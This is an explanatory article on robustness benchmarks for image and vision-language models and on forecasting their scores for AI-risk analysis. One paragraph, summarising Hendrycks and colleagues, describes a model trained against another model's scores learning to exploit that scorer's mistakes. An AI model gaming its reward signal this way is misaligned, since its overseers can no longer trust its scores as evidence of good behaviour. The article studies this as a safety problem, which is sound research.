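# Robustness benchmarks in machine learning and what their trends can forecast about AI risk

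## What robustness benchmarks measure and how scores are forecast

In machine learning, robustness is a model's capacity to keep working when its inputs differ from its training data. The difference may be accidental, such as dirt on a camera lens, or deliberate, such as a spammer rewording a message to get past a filter. A robustness benchmark is a public test that measures this capacity, usually as the percentage of altered or unfamiliar inputs that a model classifies correctly. Most researchers use these tests to compare models and training methods. Some who study AI risk also plot the scores over time alongside scores for general ability, to see whether safety is improving as fast, and a few extend the curves to forecast future scores.

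### The ordinary test and its limits

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them. Developers hold back some examples from training and measure the model's accuracy on those. A high score shows that the model has done more than memorise the training examples.

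In an ordinary benchmark, the training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning the range of possible inputs and how often each one occurs. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution if they do not. The ordinary score is a good estimate of accuracy on more in-distribution data, but it gives little information about accuracy on other data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) compares this to a software contract, since most machine learning systems come with an implicit guarantee of good performance only when the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is rare in practice and hard to check. In one of the paper's examples, a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, and often assigns high confidence to its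 wrong transcriptions.

An analyst can estimate a model's accuracy on new data from the old data if the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not. Write *p₀* for the training distribution, *p\** for the one in use, *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer. The assumption is then that *p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x)*, and the analyst gives each old example the weight *p\*(x)/p₀(x)* and recomputes the accuracy. If night-time photographs were 10 percent of the old data and are 40 percent of the new, each one gets a weight of four. The method fails when the new data are full of things the old data almost never contained, because some weights become very large and the estimate depends on a handful of examples. Verifying the assumption also requires labelled data from the new setting, which are usually missing. The practical alternative is to collect or create shifted data and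 run the model on them.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The simplest kind is corruption, which degrades an image without changing its subject, as when fog obscures a dog in a photograph. Software can imitate corruptions such as noise, blur, weather and image compression at any chosen strength, which makes corruption robustness easy to measure.

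A domain is a body of data with a common origin, such as one hospital or one camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets from real applications, gives the example of a tumour detector that is trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then used at another. The new slides are undamaged, but they come from a hospital the training data did not cover.

Sometimes every group was present in training and only the proportions change, as when a retirement home installs a voice assistant trained mostly on young adults. Koh and colleagues describe both new domains and changed mixes with one formula, in which the training data are a weighted blend of domains, *P = Σ q_d P_d*, where *P_d* is the distribution of domain *d* and *q_d* is its share. A new domain has a share of zero in training and a positive share in use, while in a changed mix the shares are positive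 in both but differ. When the mix changes, average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. If a model is right 96 percent of the time on a group that supplies 95 percent of the test, and 60 percent of the time on everyone else, its overall accuracy is still above 94 percent. Koh and colleagues therefore usually score such cases by performance on the worst-served group.

Finally, someone may choose inputs to make the model fail. A malware author, for example, can keep altering a program until a detector lets it through. Adversarial robustness is the capacity to withstand such attacks. Measuring it requires a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and know. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the permitted attack. Much research allows only tiny changes to an image, limited by a mathematical distance. In *Unsolved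 Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) advise against relying too heavily on this simplification, since a person trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the picture, and malware does not have to resemble any harmless program.

Unlike random corruption, an attack involves a search for errors. If one in ten thousand variants of an image fools a classifier, a test with random corruption will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker with time and a computer will probably find it. Average accuracy under random corruption is therefore weak evidence of accuracy under attack. Robustness to one accidental shift need not carry over to another either, so any forecast of robustness has to be for a particular shift. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruption but not a change of dataset, and a training method that improved robustness on a standard image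 collection but consistently harmed it on satellite pictures.

### Benchmarks, records and saturation

A benchmark fixes the inputs, the measure of success and the test conditions so that results from different laboratories are comparable. The state of the art is the best score published on it by a given date, which may differ from the score of a typical system in use. It improves only when someone tries to beat it, so a period without progress may mean that the problem is hard or just that few researchers are working on it.

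Record scores can also stop rising because they are near the highest level possible on a benchmark, which is usually called *saturation*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. Reaching human level is not saturation by itself, because models above that level may still differ measurably. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, scores of 95 and 96 percent have standard errors of roughly 0.7 and 0.6 points from the luck of which questions were on the test. If the errors are independent, a one-point gap is about what chance alone would produce.

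The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be below 100 percent, because some questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, writes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that probably 5 to 10 percent of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

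Accuracy scores near 100 percent can obscure differences in failure rate that matter for safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends counting "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k = −log₁₀(1 − p)* nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each added nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, but going from three nines to four raises accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, a change that a 1,000-question test could hardly detect.

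### Three ways to forecast a score

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past scores and extends it. Suppose the record on a benchmark was 40, 50 and 60 percent in three successive years. A straight line predicts 70 percent next year, then 80, 90 and 100, and then impossible scores above 100. An S-shaped logistic curve stays below 100 percent. It assumes that the odds of a correct answer, the ratio of right to wrong, grow by a constant factor, here 1.5 a year, and it predicts 69 percent next year, then 77, then 84. Both curves fit the three known scores exactly and nearly agree on the fourth, so the data are not yet enough to choose between them. The longer the forecast, the more it depends on which curve the forecaster chooses.

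A scaling law relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. A common form is *E = E∞ + aC^(−b)*, in which *E* is the error, *C* the computing power, *E∞* the error that no amount of computing power would remove, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to past models. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with real predictive signal, because the regularities have held up empirically. To predict when a model will reach a given score, though, a forecaster must also forecast the inputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030. With an illustrative *b* of 0.1, that growth would cut the error above *E∞* by 38 percent. The report also cites projections that training methods will use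 computing power two to six times more efficiently each year. Over four years, that compounds to between 16-fold and about 1,300-fold, which makes the predicted score uncertain too. A smooth law for average error can also fail to predict when models will gain a particular skill. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that larger versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could do arithmetic without having been explicitly trained to.

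The third method is to ask people for judgemental forecasts, which can draw on trends, scaling laws, the history of similar benchmarks or inside knowledge of what laboratories are working on. Organisers usually want a whole probability distribution, not just a best guess. The distribution provides credible intervals. A 90 percent credible interval of 60 to 75 means that the forecaster sees a 90 percent chance of the result falling in that range. Two people with the same best guess may have very different intervals, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for surprises.

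Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time, and 90 percent of their 90 percent intervals contain the true value. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help people decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

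Organisers of forecasting contests pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the best expected result when they report what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is a penalty of *(r − o)²*, where *r* is the reported probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.30 for reporting 100 percent and 0.25 for reporting 50 percent. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *r* and *o*, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 100 percent, and the organiser would collect exaggerated forecasts. *AI Forecasting One Year In*, by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, describes a contest, begun in 2021, that applied proper scoring to forecasts of benchmark scores. His group recruited professional forecasters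 through the platform Hypermind, which typically pays by a proper scoring rule, and asked them for probability distributions over the scores for each of the next four years.

Judging calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and few exist for AI. Sarma and colleagues list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses.

### Safety as something to measure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did much to make AI safety an experimental subject, with problems that researchers can test on current systems. Amodei and colleagues wanted to move the discussion of accidents away from speculation about superintelligent machines. They listed five problems, including robustness to distributional shift. A recurring example is an imaginary cleaning robot. If it learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors, it might cause damage by using them in an office. If it had never seen a pet before,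 it might try to wash one with soap.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats this as a safety problem partly because models can perform poorly in new settings, and partly because they can do so without any warning. A wrong medical diagnosis made with high confidence may never reach a human checker, and an automatic controller that wrongly registers a power shortage could overload a grid. Safety checks that rely on trained models are also vulnerable, since they can fail on the same strange input as the systems they guard. The paper therefore sets two goals for a model on new data. It should often perform well, and there should be some reliable signal when it performs badly.

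*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which shares two authors (Steinhardt and John Schulman) with the 2016 paper, revised the list five years later. Robustness is the first of the new list's four headings and covers rare events and adversaries. As an example of a rare event, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems reacted to odd market conditions and to each other, wiping out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. They also argue that adversarial robustness matters for more than stopping hackers. Developers often train one model to score another's behaviour, then train the second to get high scores. This training pushes the second model to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, much as an attacker would. If so, a system can go wrong without anyone malicious being involved, and adversarial robustness is part of the problem of giving AI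 systems the right goals.

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this outlook into a procedure. They write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, and place robustness under vulnerability because it makes systems less likely to break in dangerous situations but does not make those situations rarer. They ask researchers to pick a measure of the safety goal, such as accuracy under attack, and report how a new method affects both that measure and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ordinary photographs. If both rise together, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because greater ability can prevent accidents but can also make a system more dangerous. They want safety to improve by more than it would have anyway.

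Rates of progress in robustness and capabilities are hard to compare directly, because a five-point gain on a robustness test is not equivalent to a five-point gain on a mathematics test. Forecasts partly solve this problem by allowing a check of whether each benchmark score rose faster or slower than informed people expected. In the first year of Steinhardt's forecasting contest, the one robustness score fell somewhat short of its forecast, while the capability scores exceeded theirs. This comparison depends on the quality of the forecasts, since a score can fall short because progress was slow or because the forecasters were too optimistic.

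Benchmark scores and forecasts of them are useful only if the scores measure what people care about, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves quote Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, and retell the story of a governor of Delhi who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them. Researchers who compete on a benchmark have a similar but weaker incentive to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, reports significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real settings, partly because test questions leak into training data. *Safetywashing* (2024) also provides evidence that many safety benchmarks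 largely track general capability.

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score may still be a poor guide to the score's consequences. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI developments for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI's risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suspects that they did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer.

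## ImageNet-C and later tests of damaged and unusual images

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and school bus. It was the main test of image recognition for most of the 2010s. ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for corruption robustness, is a damaged copy of ImageNet's test photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it when some researchers were calling the best classifiers "superhuman", even though those classifiers still failed on blurred and snowy pictures that people recognise easily.

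### How ImageNet-C scores a model

ImageNet-C uses 15 programs to damage test photographs. Three add noise, four add blur, and three imitate snow, frost and fog. The other five change the brightness, change the contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG. Each program runs at five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

Only the test photographs are damaged. Researchers train a model on ordinary ImageNet, with other data if they like, and then test it on the damaged copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust to damage in general than it is. Earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur did not help enough with other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for use during development, including spatters of rain or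 mud.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassified 92.3 percent of images with impulse noise (scattered wrong-coloured pixels) but only 56.5 percent of those with altered brightness. The benchmark therefore divides each model's errors by AlexNet's. For a corruption *c*, the corruption error is

*CE_c = Σ_s E_(s,c) / Σ_s A_(s,c)*

where *E_(s,c)* is the model's error rate at severity *s*, *A_(s,c)* is AlexNet's, and the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

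A model can lower its mCE just by getting better at photographs in general. The relative corruption error removes this effect by subtracting each model's error on clean images:

*RCE_c = Σ_s (E_(s,c) − E_clean) / Σ_s (A_(s,c) − A_clean)*

Mean corruption error can suggest a large gain in robustness even when corruptions raise a model's error by as many points as before. On a benchmark with two corruptions, fog and pixelation, AlexNet's error is 43.5 percent on clean images, 81.9 percent in fog and 71.8 percent with pixelation. A hypothetical newer model with an error 20 points lower in each case would have errors of 23.5, 61.9 and 51.8 percent. Its corruption errors would be 61.9/81.9, or 75.6 percent, and 51.8/71.8, or 72.1 percent, so the mean would fall from 100 to 73.9. Fog would still add 38.4 points to the new model's error and pixelation would add 28.3, the same increases as for AlexNet,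 so both relative errors would be 100.

Real results were similar. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Corruption raised AlexNet's average error from 43.5 percent to about 79 percent, and ResNet-50's from 23.9 percent to about 61 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

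Subtraction introduces its own bias, because a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. If a corruption destroyed every image completely, ResNet-50 could lose 76.1 points and AlexNet only 56.5, which would give ResNet-50 a relative error of 135 even though both models would end at the same accuracy. The finding also applied only to a particular line of networks. In the same paper, ResNeXt-101, a larger design, had a relative mCE of 80.1, so some newer networks were already losing less accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did.

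A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a model's answers are when an image changes very slightly. It turns each photograph into a short sequence of frames with tiny differences between them, such as a sideways shift of one pixel. The score is the probability that the model's answer changes between frames, again divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between adjacent frames 15.6 percent of the time when they differed only slightly in scale. The two benchmarks can rank models differently. ResNet-18 did better than the older VGG-19 on ImageNet-C but worse on ImageNet-P.

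### Images selected by failure or by style

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 undamaged photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 misclassified. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They deleted every picture that the classifiers got right, along with any in which either version gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and chose clear pictures of a single object by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated mistakes, and 80 after the selection by hand. The researchers estimate human accuracy on the benchmark at about 90 percent, while a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2 percent.

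Choosing test images because a particular model got them wrong distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two classifiers are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of the first one's mistakes, the first scores zero and the second scores 90 percent, although they are equally accurate overall. Real classifiers share many mistakes, so the second would score below 90 percent, but a model still scores lower if its mistakes resemble those of the model used to choose the images.

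Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found this pattern when they plotted ImageNet-A scores against ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance, which is 0.5 percent with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They cite a similar case from language research. When researchers published Swag, a test of common sense filtered in the same way, the best model scored 59 percent and a human expert scored 85. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86. The steep rise in scores on such a test therefore comes partly from how the examples were selected, and a forecaster who takes it as the usual pace of robustness research will expect too much progress on other tests.

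ImageNet-R changes the style of the picture instead. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, tattoos, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's creators told annotators to accept only photographs, so a model trained on it has seen few such images. ResNet-50's error was 7.9 percent on photographs of these classes and 63.9 percent on the renditions. Unlike ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R was not built by selecting images that a classifier got wrong, so it does not have the same bias.

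### Whether gains on simulated damage carry over

Simulated fog is easy to produce, but it is useful as a test only if it relates to real fog. Taori and colleagues doubted that connection and compared 204 models' robustness to simulated corruption with their robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected by ImageNet's own procedure. For both, they counted only accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary score would predict. Among models that had special robustness training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24. They concluded that gains on synthetic shifts often carry over little or not at all to natural ones.

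*The Many Faces of Robustness* challenged that conclusion with four new datasets. Two were ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. In StreetView StoreFronts, a model identifies types of business from shop fronts, with separate tests for an older camera, earlier years and another country. In DeepFashion Remixed, a model identifies the clothes in pictures that vary in the clothes' size, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much is hidden. Unlike earlier datasets, these last two change one factor at a time, which makes the cause of a drop in accuracy clearer.

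The paper tested four hypotheses about what improves robustness:

- larger models
- self-attention, meaning layers that help a network relate distant parts of an image
- pretraining on a bigger dataset
- diverse data augmentation, meaning training on artificially distorted copies of the images

Two of the augmentation methods were AugMix, which blends simple edits of a picture, and the paper's own DeepAugment, which passes each picture through an image-processing network whose internal values have been randomly changed. Neither method uses the ImageNet-C corruptions.

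| Model | ImageNet-C, mCE | Real Blurry Images, error % | ImageNet-R, error % | DeepFashion Remixed, shifted score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| Larger model (ResNet-152) | 69.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| With self-attention | 70.0 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 55.3 (another attention design) |
| With ten times more labelled data | 65.8 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 58.3 |
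| With AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| With DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 56.3 |
| With both augmentations | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | not reported |

Larger models, self-attention, extra data and augmentation all helped on ImageNet-C and on real blur. On renditions, larger models and augmentation helped, but self-attention and extra data made almost no difference. On DeepFashion Remixed, every model lost between 22 and 24 points under the shift, so better ordinary accuracy could explain the gains. For shop fronts, the paper tested only augmentation. ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2 percent in North America to 56.7 percent in France, and the best method reduced the error in France only to 55.4 percent. On ImageNet-A, unlike on renditions, extra data helped more than augmentation. It raised accuracy from 2.2 to 11.4 percent, while the two augmentations together raised it only to 3.9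 percent.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues concluded that the blur and rendition results refuted the earlier claim and were a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. The results do refute the view that synthetic training can never help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had made a more careful claim, which allowed that particular synthetic shifts might predict particular natural ones. They also analysed ImageNet-R and agreed that the combined augmentations gave a substantial gain there, 11.2 points beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict.

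Much of the disagreement thus arises because the two sides considered different natural shifts. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary clear photographs, so a network that has learned to rely less on fine texture gains little accuracy on it. The same training helps with renditions because they change the texture. Photographs of shops in France differ in the architecture they show, which noise and blur don't imitate.

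With both augmentations, ResNet-50's average error fell from 65 to 45 percent on the four simulated blurs, but only from 58.7 to 51.7 percent on real blurry photographs. The methods ranked in roughly the same order on both, but the improvement was almost three times as large on the simulated blurs. Anyone forecasting real performance from an ImageNet-C trend would have to scale down the gains to account for this gap, and the right factor is unknown for most kinds of damage.

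Later evidence is mixed. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models that label every pixel of a street scene and compared their scores on the 15 simulated corruptions with their scores on photographs taken at night and in real rain, snow and fog. The overall correlation was 0.759, and they concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in. The correlations for individual corruptions varied widely. Simulated snow correlated with real snow at 0.867, but simulated fog correlated with real fog at only 0.349, and the brightness corruption with real night at 0.270. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did.

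These correlations use raw scores, so Taori and colleagues' main objection still applies. Better models tend to do better on everything, and that alone would produce a high correlation between any two tests. The evidence shows that robustness to simulated damage sometimes carries over to real shifts, mainly those that alter the image in a similar way, but a good average over 15 corruptions does not guarantee good performance in any particular condition.

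### Whether ImageNet-C is still unfamiliar

ImageNet-C was designed on the assumption that models had not seen its corruptions in training. That was reasonable when most models learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but newer models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, where blur, noise and heavy JPEG compression are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a large public collection of web images. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar damage.

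Their replacement uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours
- digital glitches that shift strips of the image sideways
- a redrawing in short vertical lines
- a layer of geometric shapes
- a scatter of pasted patches, called stickers
- a checkerboard of brightened and darkened squares

Each distortion has five strengths. With 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, this makes about 131,000 test images. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on them. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. The participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to pick a class.

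Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the new images are less familiar. The first is the search of LAION. The second is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections using the features that a trained network extracts from them. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The third is that models scored lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. This is weak evidence because they deliberately set the top distortion strengths so that either people or a mid-sized model would be reduced to guessing, so the lower scores may reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

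LAION-C separates models better. A ResNet-50 with modern training scored 81.2 percent on ordinary ImageNet and the best model 89.8, a gap of under nine points. On LAION-C they scored 19.9 and 67.5. The best human participant scored 55.2 percent and the average one 47.0. GPT-4o scored 54.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2, though both are 2024 models that their makers have since replaced. ImageNet-C still has some use for ranking models, however. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on it, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so roughly five in six pairs of models were in the same order on both.

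The best model scored 97.2 percent on the checkerboard images, compared with 63.4 percent for the best person, but people did better on mosaics and glitches. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models succeed there by using bits of the background. Models and people also made errors on rather different images, so a model that outscores people on this test may still fail on images that people would get right.

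Li and colleagues also trained one model on the LAION-C distortions to check that the images still contained enough information to be classified. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on stickers. Training on a distortion can thus by itself raise a score by more than 40 points. If similar images become common in training data, LAION-C will stop measuring how models handle unfamiliar images, as Li and colleagues believe ImageNet-C already has.

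It is less clear how much of the earlier progress came from exposure to similar images in training. The best evidence concerns style more than damage, and comes from studies of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test sets and found no significant loss of accuracy. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed all renditions and trained only on natural images. At every scale they tried, the resulting models were markedly less accurate on renditions than models trained on equally large mixed samples. CLIP apparently needs examples of the style, but not near-copies of the test images. Rising ImageNet-R scores therefore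 reflect both better generalisation and broader training data, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

### Damaged images in vision-language models

Many current systems answer written questions about pictures, and choosing one of 1,000 labels is a poor test of that. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, extended the ImageNet-C approach to these vision-language models. They used 49 kinds of alteration, 42 at three severities and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the image upside down, for a total of 133 settings. They ran 11 open-weight models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on samples of two multiple-choice tests. The 869 questions from MMBench depend heavily on the picture, while the 532 from MMMU-Pro require more specialist knowledge and reasoning. The main results cover nine of the models.

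Because models can sometimes guess an answer from the question alone, Saxena and colleagues also tested them without the pictures. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. They then expressed the drop in accuracy from each alteration as a percentage of the drop from removing the picture, so 100 percent means that the altered picture helped no more than having no picture.

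How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much scores fell. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from elastic stretching and upsampling, a resizing operation that leaves artefacts. Severe upsampling removed about two-thirds of the benefit of having a picture. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize, but did not directly test, that these alterations disrupt the small square patches into which most of the models divide an image, whereas changes in brightness leave the patches' structure intact.

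Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 alterations caused at their highest severity. Part of that drop may not reflect model error, since flipping a picture can change the right answer to a question about what is above or below something. Small differences on MMMU-Pro also deserve little weight. One model scored about half a point higher on average with damaged pictures than with clean ones, a difference of fewer than three questions out of 532.

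Depending on the model, between 64 and 90 percent of the mild alterations lowered MMBench scores by at most one point, but a few caused large failures in every model. Averages hide this pattern, which is the one that matters most for safety. An engineer who saw only the mean could miss that a routine resizing step caused most of the drop. Larger models were not reliably more robust, as the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models both failed severely on MMBench in 3.8 percent of settings.

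Training vision-language models to reason at length before answering has not fixed their weakness on corrupted images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. When both versions of a model answered a question correctly with a clean image, corrupting the image had the same effect on both in 91.1 percent of cases. Vision-R1, for instance, scored 59.5 percent on clean mathematical problems, compared with 46.6 percent for its base model, but kept a slightly smaller share of its accuracy under corruption.

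The same researchers then left the images clear and added true but irrelevant details, such as an extra label on a diagram, to 506 problems. All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than their base models. The five built on Qwen2.5-VL lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, against 6.3 for the base model, and the added detail often appeared as evidence in their wrong answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 81.6 to 78.1 percent. ImageNet-C could not have revealed this weakness, because its corruptions make images harder to see without adding anything misleading.

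## Predicting accuracy on new data from accuracy on old data

A model's ordinary test accuracy often predicts its accuracy on shifted data to within a percentage point or two. When researchers plot models' accuracy under shift against their ordinary accuracy, the points fall almost exactly on a line for many benchmarks. This is the most precise forecasting result in robustness research. But the line only relates two scores of the same model and doesn't show how scores change over time, so predicting accuracy under shift in a future year also requires a forecast of ordinary accuracy.

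### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019 researchers had tuned models on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years, and the high scores might have held only for those photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a new test set, ImageNetV2, built by following the original procedure. The pictures came from Flickr and had been uploaded at around the same time as the originals. At least ten crowd workers judged each picture to decide whether it showed its class. The final set has 10,000 images, which workers judged to show their class about as often as the original ones.

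Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average, and the best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Chance could account for only about one point. If the cause were overfitting to the old photographs, newer models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one, since their designers had had longer to tune them. Instead, each extra point on the old set came with about 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. (Overfitting that cost every model the same amount would escape this test.)

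Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder for models, and two more test sets from the same pool of pictures supported this. Workers had accepted the ImageNetV2 pictures 73 percent of the time on average. On a set with 85 percent acceptance, models lost only 3.2 points of accuracy, and on one with 93 percent they gained 2.1. Scores on a new test set depend on fine details of how people collect it, so a forecast made before any model is tested could easily be wrong by ten points. After testing a few models, a forecaster can use the line relating their old and new scores to predict how other models will score.

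On ImageNet the fitted line was *new = 1.11 × old − 20.2*, in percentage points. It cannot hold everywhere, since it predicts negative accuracy for any model below about 18 percent. The fit improves on probit axes, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The probit of an accuracy *a*, written *Φ⁻¹(a)*, is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *a* of the area to its left, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted 50 ImageNet models this way and found

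*Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.946 × Φ⁻¹(old) − 0.309*

Applied to five of Recht and colleagues' models, the two formulas give these predictions:

| Model | Old test, % | New test, % | Straight line predicts | Probit line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method from before deep networks) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 25.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 62.0 |
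| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 72.2 |

Recht and colleagues offer a model of how such a line could arise. Each classifier has a skill *s* and each image a difficulty *τ*, and the chance of a correct answer is *Φ(s − τ)*. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, average accuracy is *Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))*. On probit axes, accuracy on any test set is then linear in skill, so accuracy on one test set is linear in accuracy on another. The derivation assumes that the same images are hard for all models.

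### Effective robustness

By effective robustness, Taori and colleagues mean accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary score would predict. They tested their 204 models under 213 conditions and fitted a baseline to the 78 with standard training. If *acc₁* is a model's ordinary accuracy, *acc₂* its accuracy under shift and *β* the fitted baseline, the effective robustness of model *f* is

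*ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))*

Suppose model A scores 80 percent on ImageNet and 75 on ImageNetV2, while model B scores 90 and 76. B is more accurate on both. But the probit line above predicts 68.7 percent for A and 81.7 for B, so A's effective robustness is +6.3 points and B's is −5.7.

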